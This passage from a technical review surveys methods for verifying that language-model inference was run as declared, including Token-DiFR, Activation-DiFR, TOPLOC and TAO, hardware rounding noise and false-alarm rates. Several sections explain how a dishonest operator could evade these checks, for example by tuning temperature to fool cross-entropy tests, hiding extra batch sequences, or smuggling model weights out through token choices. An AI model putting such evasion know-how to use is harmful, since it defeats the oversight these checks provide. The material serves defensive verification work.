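| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

By the stricter measure, 300 tokens are not quite enough to detect 4-bit weights, but 1,000 are. Detecting the milder change to an 8-bit cache takes several thousand. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch of tokens at random from all of a set-up's output. The same number of tokens from a single answer might be weaker evidence, because scores within one text are probably correlated.

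The test did not detect the small rise in temperature. A temperature of 1.1 increases the noise by a tenth, which rarely changes the winning token, and when it does, the margin is narrow. The scores therefore stayed within the range of honest A100 runs. When the prover and verifier both used the reference set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A statistical test can work across different hardware, but it is more sensitive when the hardware matches.

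Software can widen the honest range even more than hardware. Hugging Face runs of the largest model had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of the main honest pool, so the results above are for vLLM provers only. When the Hugging Face runs were included, 4-bit weights remained easy to detect but the 8-bit cache did not. Karvonen and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide which software differences to tolerate.

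Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random among the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. On Llama, both versions were detectable in batches of modest size. On the largest Qwen model, the top-2 version could not be detected from the average score. A batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 of these random picks, and roughly half match the token the model would have chosen anyway. When the researchers set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, the test separated buggy from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such detectors in parallel, each suited to a different kind of failure.

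A simpler check ignores the seed and uses cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the claimed tokens are under the verifier's model. It detected the change in temperature, but it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization, and a prover can evade it. Karvonen and colleagues ran degraded versions of Llama and adjusted the temperature until their average cross-entropy matched the reference. Cross-entropy detection fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. With 4-bit weights, this adjustment raised the average Token-DiFR score from 0.04 to 0.05.

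### Treating the probabilities as uncertain

Token-DiFR's gap does not directly give the probability that an honest prover would have produced the token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) needed that probability in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to defend against an attacker who controls an inference server and smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The defender wants to limit the attacker to tokens that an honest server could plausibly have chosen.

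Their approach treats the model's probabilities as themselves uncertain. Each honest run on a context x computes a slightly different list of probabilities p, so p is a random draw from some distribution 𝒫(x). For a fixed seed σ, the probability of token t is then

P(t | σ) = Pr[Sample(p, σ) = t], with p drawn from 𝒫(x).

The fixed-seed posterior distribution gives the share of honest runs that would output each token with a given seed. If rounding never varied, one token would have a probability of 1 and all others 0.

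Measuring this share directly would require many reruns for every token, so Rinberg and colleagues approximate the numerical noise with a Gaussian. In the earlier example, suppose each logit carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two logits then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. "Lake" needs a shift of 0.1 to overtake "river", which happens about 24% of the time. "Sea" needs a shift of 1.1, nearly eight standard deviations, which practically never happens.

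Hugging Face and Ollama, another program for running models, instead lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, use the seed to pick a point u on it, and output the token whose interval contains u. In the example, "river" occupies the interval from 0 to 0.55, "lake" from 0.55 to 0.92, and "sea" the rest. If u is 0.54, the verifier expects "river", but a slight downward shift in the boundary would produce "lake". Rinberg and colleagues center a Gaussian on u and measure how much of it falls in each interval. With a standard deviation of 0.01, "river" gets 84%, "lake" 16%, and "sea" essentially nothing.

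These estimates depend on the assumed noise, and GPU noise is not always Gaussian. In tests on answers to 500 prompts, the method gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B had sampled correctly. This rate is close to the share of correctly sampled tokens that fell outside the verifier's cut-off in Karvonen and colleagues' data, so the cut-off may be the cause here too.

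Rinberg and colleagues reduce the problem by also measuring each token's rank among the raw logits. Most sampled tokens rank in the top 16 or so. A token with a low posterior score but a high rank counts as "suspicious", and only one that fails both checks counts as "dangerous". An attacker can still hide some information in the token choices that pass.

Rinberg and colleagues do not recommend a single way to pool the scores. An attacker might put the stolen data in all of one user's answers, in the first token of many users' answers, or in all of one GPU's output. An average that reveals one of these patterns can miss another.

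For ordinary inference checks, the extra modeling seems to add little. Karvonen and colleagues tried a likelihood version of their score and found at most modest gains, mostly for bugs. They kept the plain gap as their default because its only adjustable setting is the cap.

### Fingerprints of activations

Output tokens reveal little about which model ran, because a degraded model usually produces the same token as the correct one. Its activations differ even when the tokens match. A prover could send the activations with its answer, but they are large. The final layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens at two bytes per number.

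*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much smaller fingerprint, made from the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. To save space, the prover treats each position and its value as a point and sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all the points. The verifier recomputes the activations, finds its own largest ones and checks them against the polynomial. According to the paper, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for 32 tokens and tolerates differences between GPU types and in the order of operations.

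*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on answers generated on computers it did not trust. Validators used TOPLOC to check the answers up to 100 times faster than contributors could generate them, and could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample. Contributors received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, and they did not know in advance which batches the validators would check.

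Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, replaces the largest activations with a random projection. Let a be the prover's activation vector for one token, with D numbers, and let P be a matrix with k rows, where k is much smaller than D. Both sides generate the same P from a shared seed. Its rows are random directions at right angles to one another. The prover sends

f = Pa,

which is only k numbers. The verifier computes its own vector â, projects it to f̂ = Pâ, and takes the distance ‖f − f̂‖₂ as the score.

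The projection discards most of the vector, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections of this kind keep distances approximately in proportion, with better accuracy as k grows. On average, the squared distance between two fingerprints is k/D times the squared distance between the full vectors. Every number in the fingerprint combines all D activations, so a small change anywhere in the vector can affect the fingerprint.

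On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights exceeded 0.999 with two output tokens. The stricter AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR.

Karvonen and colleagues compared how much data a prover must send to reveal an 8-bit cache using their Activation-DiFR fingerprints and using TOPLOC's, at a stricter AUC of at least 0.999. For Llama on matching H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. (The averages can be below one byte because the prover fingerprints only some of the tokens.) For the largest Qwen model, generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. They were comparing their own method with a rival's, but they trained a detector for each in the same way. This probably helped TOPLOC,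 because its original form applies one threshold to all models, and they found that form unsuccessful at detecting small deviations such as quantization.

Neither kind of fingerprint reveals how the prover chose its tokens. A prover could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints. This would save little money, because the prover would still have to run the full model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR to check both the model and the sampling.

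The ordinary AUC can be misleading. In Karvonen and colleagues' table, Activation-DiFR got about 0.87 for runs with the wrong seed, although activations cannot reveal the seed. The stricter AUC was 0.51, practically chance. The likely explanation is that the classifier picked up small differences between the hardware in the honest pool and the single prover's hardware, which Karvonen and colleagues note can happen.

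### What the prover must provide

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison is simpler when both sides can fix the hardware and software and use batch-invariant kernels. They argue for statistical tests because real services run on several types of GPU, with custom kernels and different engines, and customers may want to compare suppliers that have none of these in common. A statistical verifier doesn't need the batch size at each pass or the exact library versions, and an operator can change its software as long as the scores stay within the range expected from honest runs.

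The DiFR paper describes Token-DiFR as having "zero additional cost" for the prover. It works with unmodified vLLM, and the evidence is the tokens that the prover already sends to its customers. Activation-DiFR requires modifying the engine to compute and store fingerprints, but it doesn't require a shared sampling seed.

Rinberg and colleagues emphasize that the operator can separate security from speed by running fast, frequently updated software on its main servers and using a small isolated server to check a random sample of answers with simple code that seldom changes. If 1% of answers were bad, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

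The verifier still needs the model's weights, so a customer can check suppliers of open models but not a company that keeps its weights secret. For Token-DiFR, the verifier must also reproduce the sampling procedure exactly. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, which doesn't draw a random number when only one token is left after the cut-off. If the verifier draws one there, its later random numbers won't match Ollama's.

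Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, raises a similar problem. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, so the verifier needs to know how each token was generated. Both papers propose ways to handle this but test none of them.

Greedy decoding needs no seed, because the verifier only has to check whether each token had the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues used it in November 2025 to test five public suppliers of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit reference and the same model with an 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-16-bit service Groq advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its score was close to that of the model with 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template,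 which probably explains much of their divergence. A supplier could cheat this test by running the proper model only for greedy requests.

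## Which changes in how a workload was run does each method detect?

A verifier looking for undeclared work cares how many GPUs ran the model, while a customer testing a supplier has little reason to care as long as it is the advertised model. In decode, a GPU spends much of each step reading the model's weights from memory, and it reads them once per step whether the batch holds eight sequences or twelve. A prover who declares eight sequences can therefore run four more alongside them with little extra time per step. The eight declared answers come from the right model and would pass any quality check. The only trace of the other four is in the rounding of the declared answers, which matches a batch of twelve instead of eight.

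Parallelism matters because it reflects how many GPUs a job occupied. A prover who declares that four GPUs shared each layer, but uses only two, can use the other two for undeclared work. Cankaya also lists kernel optimization as a way to hide computation, since a kernel faster than the declared one frees time on the same chip.

On matching hardware, an exact replay can detect any of these changes that alters even one bit. Cankaya's 2026 experiments also tested which changes a verifier could still detect with a different type of GPU.

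### Measuring a change against hardware noise

Cankaya expresses the visibility of a change as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖y(A) − y(B)‖₂ / Δ(hardware).

y(A) is the output the prover claims, produced with settings A on one type of GPU, and y(B) is the verifier's replay with settings B on another type. The numerator is the average distance between these outputs. The denominator is the average distance between outputs from the two types of GPU when the settings match. If outputs with matching settings differ by 0.5 on average, and outputs with the wrong attention algorithm differ by 5.25, the ratio is 10.5. A ratio near 1 means the wrong setting adds no noticeable difference beyond the ordinary one between the GPUs.

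The cross-hardware tests used A100s and H100s and compared log-probabilities. The tests of attention, batch size and tensor parallelism used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and texts of 10,000 tokens. The tests of quantization and the Marlin kernel used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table combines the ratios with the results on matching hardware, including those in the December 2025 post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*. A dash means Cankaya reports no ratio. The table leaves out sampling settings, which affect the choice of token but not the arithmetic.

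| Visible on | Change | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different and matching hardware | Another model or input | – | – |
| Different and matching hardware | Quantization method (AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different and matching hardware | Attention algorithm | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Matching hardware only | Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Matching hardware only | Tensor parallelism over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | – |
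| Matching hardware only | Batch size in decode, replayed by decode | – | 1.03 |
| Matching hardware only | Batch size in prefill, texts below about 4,000 tokens | – | – |
| Matching hardware only | CUDA update that changes the kernels in use | – | – |
| Neither | Batch size in prefill, longer texts | 1.08 | – |
| Neither | Batch size in decode, replayed by prefill | – | 0.98 |
| Neither | Batch sizes that happen to give identical outputs | – | – |
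| Neither | Pipeline parallelism | – | – |
| Neither | Contents of the other sequences in the batch | – | – |
| Neither | Number of concurrent CUDA streams | – | – |
| Neither | CUDA update that leaves the kernels in use unchanged | – | – |

In the Marlin row, vLLM falls back on ExLlama when Marlin is off, and ExLlama's results vary from run to run. If a prover declares Marlin but runs ExLlama, an exact replay will almost certainly expose the change. But the replay will also fail if the prover declares ExLlama and really runs it, so the verifier has to rule that kernel out in advance.

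A verifier without matching hardware can thus check the settings that most affect the quality of the answers, but not the ones that would point to undeclared work. Neither kind of verifier can detect a change in pipeline parallelism. If a prover declares that a model's layers were spread over four GPUs but actually used two, the computed values show no sign of it.

### Why a different algorithm stands out

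According to the December post, changes of algorithm remain visible because they are "qualitatively different math" and not just rounding errors. This is true of a switch between the quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ, which turn the same weights into different 4-bit numbers. One might store 0.137 as 0.12 and the other as 0.15, so the two models would give different answers even on a computer that never rounded.

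The Marlin test is a control for this explanation. Switching Marlin on or off changes the kernel but not the GPTQ weights, and the ratio is 0.99. Replacing the GPTQ weights with AWQ weights gives a ratio of 26.7, nearly all of which must come from the different weights rather than the different kernel.

The explanation fits attention less well. Cankaya compared three implementations: eager, which carries out the textbook steps in order; SDPA, PyTorch's built-in function; and FlashAttention. All three compute the same formula and would agree exactly without rounding, but they round at different points. Eager attention writes its table of scores to memory in the model's 16-bit format. FlashAttention works through the earlier tokens in blocks, keeps running totals in 32 bits, and rescales those totals whenever a block contains a larger score than any before it. Rounding to 16 bits at an extra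 point produces much larger errors than reordering a sum in 32 bits, which probably explains why attention stands out. The reported ratio is an average over the three implementations, so some pairs may be harder to tell apart than others.

Changing the batch size or tensor parallelism usually alters only the order in which numbers are summed. Moving to another type of GPU also changes that order, throughout the model, so a verifier using a different type of GPU has to find a small rounding difference among many similar ones.

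Cankaya's rough ranking of effect sizes agrees with this. Number format and quantization come first, followed by attention implementation and then GPU type, with prefill versus decode, batch size and tensor parallelism all below that. GPU type therefore separates the larger effects that Cankaya found visible across hardware from the smaller ones that were hidden.

### Batch sizes with identical outputs

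Even on matching hardware, the output bits do not always identify a single batch size. Cankaya kept the first sequence of a batch fixed while adding others, and found that neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five in decode, sometimes produced identical outputs for the first sequence. The paper calls such groups of sizes equivalence classes.

These groups arise because kernels process matrix rows in blocks sized to suit the tensor cores. In decode, batches of four and five can fit in the same block and go through the same kernel, which then adds each row's products in the same order. The groups became rarer as the text grew, probably because the software may split attention's longer sums differently for five sequences than for four.

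For any length, the groups were the same for every prompt. A verifier can therefore map them in advance and choose which positions to check. For example, if batch sizes four and five agree at 1,000 tokens but not at 3,000, a prover who hides a fifth sequence would pass a check at 1,000 tokens and fail one at 3,000.

The verifier should also put each sequence back in its original position in the batch. Cankaya always measured the first sequence, but *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* reports that a prompt's position can influence the output too.

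In prefill, an extra prompt is more likely to change the kernel when the prompts are short. With two prompts of 500 tokens, the library may split the sums to keep the GPU busy, then stop splitting them when a third prompt is added. Eight prompts of 5,000 tokens keep the GPU busy without splitting, so the library may well use the same kernel for seven prompts as for eight. Cankaya found that as prompts got longer, the differences between batch sizes disappeared first among the larger batches, and above roughly 4,000 tokens they disappeared entirely.

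This corrects the December post, which listed batch size in prefill as invariant without any condition on length. Short prompts carry information about the batch, but many real prompts are too long to do so. Cankaya cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model suppliers, showing that in late 2025 the average prompt was about 5,400 tokens and the average answer 600. For long prompts, the verifier has to look for undeclared neighbors in the decode phase.

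### Decoded text checked in one pass

Replaying decode is slow, so the statistical methods check a finished answer in a single prefill pass. Cankaya tested whether such a pass can reveal the batch size used in decode. The prover generated outputs by decode at various batch sizes on A100s, and the verifier replayed them by prefill, also on A100s. The ratio was 0.98. Its denominator is presumably the ordinary distance between decode and prefill results at the declared batch size, since the test used only one type of GPU. If so, a false declaration left the results no further apart than a true one.

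The likely reason is that prefill and decode run different kernels, so the rounding in a prefill pass doesn't match that of decode at batch size four or eight. Changing the phase therefore affects verification much as changing the chip does. Even an honest prover's bits will not match, so the verifier must go back to a tolerance despite having the right GPU.

To check the batch size, the verifier has to repeat the decode steps one by one, feeding in the prover's tokens, in a batch of the declared size. The other slots in the batch can hold any text of the right length, because in Cankaya's tests their contents never affected the result. If the prover has recorded whole batches, the verifier can instead replay a recorded batch and check all its sequences with the compute needed to check one.

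Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR check answers by prefill, so they can't detect a change in batch size even when the GPUs match. This doesn't matter for their purpose, because Karvonen and colleagues count even changes in tensor parallelism or GPU as honest variation.

### Could more samples reveal the hidden changes?

Cankaya marks changes in batch size and tensor parallelism as not detectable across hardware. A ratio near 1 means that a typical single comparison cannot detect these changes, but a verifier with thousands of comparisons might still notice a small, consistent shift.

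Suppose that the batch size and the hardware cause independent errors. Independent errors in a long list of numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so their squares add, as in Pythagoras' theorem. If the batch effect is r times as large as the hardware effect, then

SNR² = 1 + r².

The prefill ratio of 1.08 gives r = √(1.08² − 1), or about 0.41, and the decode ratio of 1.03 gives about 0.25. A batch effect two fifths the size of the hardware effect is not negligible, but it lengthens the total distance by only 8%.

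The number of comparisons needed to detect an 8% increase depends on how much the distances vary between texts. If their standard deviation is 30% of their average, the average of n comparisons has a standard error of 30%/√n. An 8% increase then reaches three standard errors after about 130 comparisons, and a 3% increase after 900. Running that many comparisons would be practical, but the 30% is an assumption. Cankaya reports neither the spread of the distances nor the number of samples behind each ratio, so the published figures don't establish that the increases are "not detectable" in pooled samples.

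They cannot support the estimate of 0.41 either. Independent effects can only push the ratio above 1, yet the ratio for tensor parallelism was 0.90. If sampling error explains that shortfall, the error is larger than the 0.08 by which the ratio of 1.08 exceeds 1. The 1.08 also comes from texts of 10,000 tokens, and Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected prefill at that length. If that was true in this test, the real ratio was exactly 1 and the extra 0.08 is noise. Otherwise, the 4,000-token threshold does not hold everywhere.

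Pooling would also require an accurate baseline, because the verifier can notice an 8% increase only if it knows the honest distance to within a few percent. In Cankaya's comparison of seven GPU products, the nonzero distances between products ranged from 0.450 to 0.576, so the verifier would need to calibrate each pair of products separately, and probably each model and text length as well.

The assumption that effects are independent and additive may be wrong. Cankaya reports that rounding differences from separate causes approximately add up. The main evidence is that correcting mismatches one after another steadily reduced the remaining error in a software simulation of the GPUs. But each combination of chip and settings might instead produce an unrelated pattern of rounding errors of about the same size. Any two combinations would then be about equally far apart, whether they differed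 in one setting or three. The ratio would be 1 however strongly the batch size affected the bits, and averaging more distances would not help. The narrow range of distances between GPU products is consistent with this possibility.

Karvonen and colleagues' published data allow a large-scale test of pooling, but only for tensor parallelism and with a prefill check. The next table shows averages of a variant of their token score that grows roughly with the square of the gap between the claimed token and the expected one. Each average covers about 400,000 to 790,000 tokens. The standard errors after the ± signs are calculated from the published standard deviations and token counts, assuming independent tokens. Correlation between tokens would probably make them larger. The verifier always used one H200.

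| Prover's hardware | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 0.82 ± 0.12 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.05 |
| Four H200s, tensor parallelism | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.10 | 2.28 ± 0.13 |
| One A100 | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 1.05 ± 0.11 | 40.96 ± 0.90 |
| Four A100s, tensor parallelism | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 2.48 ± 0.13 |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, pooling does not reveal a change in the type or number of GPUs, because neither moves the average by more than chance would. A prover with the verifier's own set-up scores as high as one with four A100s. The difference between decode and prefill is already present in every row, and changing the GPUs adds nothing measurable to it. Using 4-bit weights does raise the average, to about 30 on Llama and 46 on Qwen.

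For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, four-way tensor parallelism on H200s raises the average from 0.27 to 2.28, far more than the standard errors. On A100s, it lowers the average from 40.96 to 2.48. A verifier with an H200 who knew both A100 averages could probably tell one A100 from four within a few thousand tokens. Rounding in a different order seems unlikely to cause such a large gap. The single A100 may have used a different kernel for the expert sub-networks, but the data are not enough to confirm this. Whatever the cause, a difference in hardware does not always hide tensor parallelism, and Cankaya's ratio of 0.90 comes from a model without experts.

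Averages like these also discard much of the evidence, because they record how far apart two results are but not in which direction, which a classifier can learn. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* describes one trained on the text that 30 combinations of inference engine, attention software and GPU produced for the same prompts. The prompts included yes-or-no questions, which test prefill, and requests to repeat a rare string of characters, where a tiny difference can change the answer. With greedy decoding, 113 prompts were enough to identify the engine, the attention software and the type of GPU every time. The paper acknowledges that much of this amounts to lookup, because a system that always gives the same answers only has to be matched with its own entry in the training data.

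In another test, the paper's classifier was trained on text from systems running batches of 32, 64 and 128, then tested on text from systems running batches of 256. It identified the correct GPU 97% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 85% for Llama 3.2 and 68% for Qwen3-4B, where guessing would give 33%. The paper takes this as evidence that the method is robust. The errors show that batch size changes the text, sometimes enough to make one GPU look like another. A classifier might therefore be able to learn to identify the batch size itself, but the paper did not test this.

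## How often would an honest operator be accused?

A verifier who narrows the tolerance to catch smaller changes also flags more honest computations. The number of these false alarms depends more on rare large differences between honest runs than on the typical difference, which is tiny.

When Karvonen and colleagues used an H200 to check honest Llama 3.1 8B output from an A100, at least 99% of the Token-DiFR scores rounded to zero. One in 1,000 exceeded 0.12, one in 10,000 exceeded 1.77, and one in 100,000 exceeded 4.33. The standard deviation was 0.04, so the last figure is more than 100 standard deviations above the average, which Gaussian noise would practically never produce.

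### Where honest outliers come from

Ordinary near-ties between tokens can't explain scores this large, because the score is the gap between the two tokens, which is then small. (A check that asked only whether the tokens matched would count every such swap as a full mismatch.)

A near-tie at the sampler's cut-off can cause a larger discrepancy. Suppose an unlikely token lies on the cut-off, and the seed gives it so much noise that it would win if admitted. If the verifier's GPU admits the token and the prover's does not, the prover outputs a different token, which may trail the unlikely one by several points in the verifier's calculation. One of Karvonen and colleagues' test runs supports this explanation. The prover kept only the top 85% of the total probability instead of 95%, deliberately excluding many such tokens. On Llama, one score in 100 then exceeded 1.12 and one in 1,000 exceeded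 3.48.

Rounding error also varies within a model, as Yao, Su and colleagues found in *TAO* (2026). TAO is a protocol for checking neural networks run on someone else's hardware, and it sets separate error limits for each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. Across GPU types, the average error stayed roughly level from a model's first operation to its last, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but spiked at individual operations.

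Cancellation is a likely cause of such spikes. In a 32-bit format, numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If a sum of such numbers nearly cancels and leaves 0.01, a rounding error of 0.00006 is 0.6% of the result, although it was negligible compared with the numbers being summed.

Unusual inputs can also produce outliers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that random numbers have a higher cross-entropy than sequential numbers even when both are sampled correctly, because each random number is harder to predict. A cross-entropy test calibrated on ordinary conversation could therefore flag an honest supplier whose customers mostly ask for random strings. Token-DiFR is less affected by this, but text with many plausible next tokens probably still contains more near-ties.

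Outliers also cluster. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API and found that the answers rarely diverged, and when they did, it was mostly at a few token positions. If an honest answer fails a check at one of these positions, a second answer to the same prompt may well fail too, so the second failure adds little evidence of cheating.

### Maximum, mean, percentile or capped mean

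The verifier has to reduce thousands of scores to one number, and the method used determines how much a few outliers affect the result. The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, excluding infinite scores.

| Summary of the scores | Honest, one A100 | 8-bit cache | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Exceeded by 1 in 100 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
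| Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | 4.02 | 1.80 | 3.07 |
| Exceeded by 1 in 10,000 | 6.53 | 3.62 | 4.88 |
| Exceeded by 1 in 100,000 | 9.13 | 6.04 | 7.88 |

A verifier who judged operators by their highest token score would accuse the honest one first. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the honest A100's highest score would typically be around 9, which is higher than either cheat's. The highest score also tends to rise with sample size. If one honest token in 10,000 exceeds a limit, a batch of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

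Averaging dilutes outliers, but they still make the mean unstable. The honest A100 scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the verifier needs about 600 tokens for the 0.03 gap between honest and 4-bit output to reach three standard errors. Honest runs on four A100s had a standard deviation of only 0.06, at which about 36 tokens would be enough.

The 99th percentile separates 4-bit weights from the honest A100, but it misses any fault that affects fewer than one token in 100, because it doesn't depend on how large the values above it are. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug whose top-2 version affects at most 1% of tokens. With prover and verifier both on an H200, that version left the 99th percentile at 0.00 but raised the 99.9th from 0.01 to 1.86.

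Capping each score before averaging limits the effect of large differences while preserving small ones. Suppose that in 1,000 honest tokens, eight score 0.5, two score 6 and the rest score zero, while in 1,000 tokens from a cheating prover, 40 score 0.4 and the rest score zero. Both means are 0.016. With a cap of 1, the honest mean falls to 0.006 and the cheating prover's mean stays at 0.016. However, a score of 50 then counts no more than a score of 1, so a prover can concentrate its deviations in a few tokens.

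Running several detectors covers more kinds of failure, but each one adds false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of honest batches would together flag 4.9%.

The verifier must also decide which honest runs to base the threshold on. Karvonen and colleagues pooled several GPU types and flagged only provers that diverged more than the pool, because a prover that diverges less may have the same GPU as the verifier. They also suggest a simpler method for practical use, in which the verifier takes one reference set-up, makes a small deliberate change such as an 8-bit cache, and tolerates any difference up to that size. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier using the 8-bit cache this way would accuse an honest prover that used Hugging Face, since those runs had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the cache.

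### Limits from theory and from measurement

TAO sets limits in two ways, one derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and the other from measurements. The derivation starts from the standard model of rounding, in which every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division returns

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions. If every error is as large as possible and they all point the same way, the total error is at most

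γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), with γ ≈ (n − 1)u.

Real rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, γ can be reduced to about 4u√(n − 1), and the limit still holds with probability at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, the strict γ is about 0.00024 and the probabilistic γ is about 0.000015, 16 times smaller.

Up to seven in 10,000 honest sums may exceed the probabilistic limit, and one matrix multiplication can contain millions of sums. This hardly matters in practice, because errors are far below the limit. The assumption that errors average zero is more of a problem on tensor cores, which, as Cankaya describes them, cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. Cutting off digits always moves a number toward zero, so the errors need not average zero. Yao and colleagues avoided the issue by using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with the tensor-core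 shortcut turned off, but most language models run in 16 bits or fewer on tensor cores.

To set the measured limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs on four types of GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operation, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs number by number and recorded 22 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, from the 1st to the 100th (the maximum). At each percentile, they took the largest value across all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by 3. Each operation therefore has 44 limits, and an output fails if its differences exceed any of them.

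On the two language models tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. On Qwen3-8B, most measured errors were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and most theoretical limits were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². On ResNet-152, an image classifier, both were around 10⁻⁵.

The factor of 3 matters because the limits are based on only 50 inputs. A new input is as likely as any of those 50 to be the most extreme of the 51, so without a margin, about one honest input in 51 would exceed a given limit on the pair of GPUs that set it. Yao and colleagues found that leaving out one input usually changed their percentiles by 2% or less, but they report this for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, and false alarms are more likely to come from the 99th and 100th.

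### What TAO's error rates establish

Yao and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 1,000 honest inputs and recorded no false disputes. They then tested whether a dishonest operator could change a model's output while staying within the limits. Under the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attempts on each model succeeded. Under the probabilistic limits, attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded up to 2.4% of the time, depending on how far the target token was behind the top token, and none succeeded on the other two models. The worst-case limits were much too loose, allowing up to 12.6% of attempts to succeed on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large.

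The zero success rate for attacks does not cover near-ties. On Qwen3-8B, judging by the published figures, the target tokens trailed the leading token by about 22 logits on average. The attacks closed this gap by about 0.8 logits within the measured limits at their basic scale, and by about 2 logits within limits three times as loose. Many real gaps are smaller than that. Khan and Navin Kumar R, for example, found near-ties of at most 0.375 at about one position in nine. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a tolerated difference can flip the choice of token in a near-tie, and propose that the parties agree on a tie-break rule in advance.

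With no false disputes in 1,000 runs, the experiment rules out a false-dispute rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible. If honest runs caused disputes at a rate q, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent runs would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is 0.3%. The checker compares the final output first and examines earlier operations only if that comparison fails. An honest run that passes therefore provides little evidence about the limits for the thousands of operations before the last.

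The result also applies only to the kind of set-up that Yao and colleagues calibrated. They warn that a new device, kernel or library can push honest results past the old limits, "potentially causing benign disputes". They advise approving a list of configurations in advance and recalibrating whenever an honest operator adopts a new one.

### From one check to thousands

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one check can be unworkable for a monitoring program. Cankaya describes a verifier who samples 50 batches of 64 sequences, or 3,200 checks. If the verifier does this every day and each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest operator faces about three false alarms a day. At 0.3%, the highest rate compatible with TAO's experiment, the operator would face nearly ten a day. At 1%, the rate at which Karvonen and colleagues report their stricter results, the operator would face 32.

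For an honest operator to have only a 1% chance of any alarm on a given day, the rate q must satisfy

1 − (1 − q)³²⁰⁰ = 0.01,

which gives about 3 in a million. By the same reasoning as for TAO's 1,000 runs, demonstrating such a rate would take about a million honest checks without an alarm, or 300 days of monitoring at this pace.

The chance of falsely flagging an honest answer depends on both the false-alarm rate and whether that rate applies per token or per answer. Rinberg and colleagues' basic rule flags individual tokens, with the threshold set on honest traffic to give a chosen false-alarm rate. They report a rate below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If either figure applies per token, an honest 600-token answer has a 99.8% chance of at least one flag at 1% and a 6% chance at 0.01%.

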